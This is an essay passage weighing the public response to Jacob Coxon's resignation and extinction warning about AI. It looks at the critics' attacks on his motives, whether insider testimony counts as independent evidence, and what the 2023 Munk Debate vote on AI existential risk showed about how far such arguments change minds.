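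In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked on advanced AI and that he planned his announcement for maximum effect. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and admits that part of the story about Coxon's funding is online gossip. Lambert considers the planning normal for anyone who leaves a job with a message. Marcus, who rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030, defended Coxon against false stories about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic.

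Coxon's past is somewhat relevant, because if he already expected a catastrophe when he joined the industry, his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming there. Christiano's warning is more informative here because he had been more hopeful before. The insiders who agreed with Coxon shouldn't count as fully independent witnesses, since they know one another and read the same arguments. They also chose to reply, while colleagues who disagreed may have stayed silent.

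In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Nathan Hamiel (2026) calls the claim preposterous and says Coxon has been "huffing the fumes" of his surroundings. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its staff as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, those replying to Hubinger should question the framing rather than the number.

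Philip Ball is right that people who build AI aren't automatically experts on what it will do to the world. They know how the systems work, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments would respond and how easily a virus would spread. This is a good reason to consult more kinds of experts, but not to think the risk is low, because the new experts might be worried too.

One way to separate the two kinds of argument is to imagine someone else making the claim. Hubinger's written statement that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence would be exactly as true or false if it came from a retired professor with no shares and no political friends. But Coxon's report of what his colleagues fear in private depends on his honesty, so people were entitled to ask about his character. Several of those colleagues then confirmed the report.

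The same test applies to people who explain scepticism by self-interest or denial. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers need, so he would lose a lot of money if governments restricted them. But he would have the same interest if AI were perfectly safe, so it is a reason to give his word less weight, not to believe the opposite. Shariatmadari asks readers to watch for their own motivated reasoning when they weigh the case for danger. This is good advice, since few people want to believe that their children may die. But someone who dismisses every objection as denial could never learn from a sceptic that the argument for danger contains a mistake.

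### A vote before and after

A debate in Toronto in June 2023 gives some idea of how far such arguments move people. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held it to consider whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark said it did, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell said it didn't. Support for the motion fell by only about three points, from about 67% of the audience beforehand to about 64% afterwards, but the sceptics won because the organisers give victory to the side that gains votes.

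More people may have changed their minds than this suggests. If 10% of the audience had moved towards the motion and 13% away from it, the totals would have looked the same. The motion also didn't specify the size of the threat, so a person could have become much less worried during the evening without changing their vote.

Nobody held a vote before and after Coxon's posts to measure any change in opinion, and the number of views doesn't show how many readers believed him. As Philip Ball notes, the claims weren't new. Readers mostly learned that people inside the companies believed them. This was a good reason to reconsider for anyone who had ignored the danger because they thought only cranks took it seriously, but readers who already knew about Hinton's warnings and the surveys of researchers learned much less.
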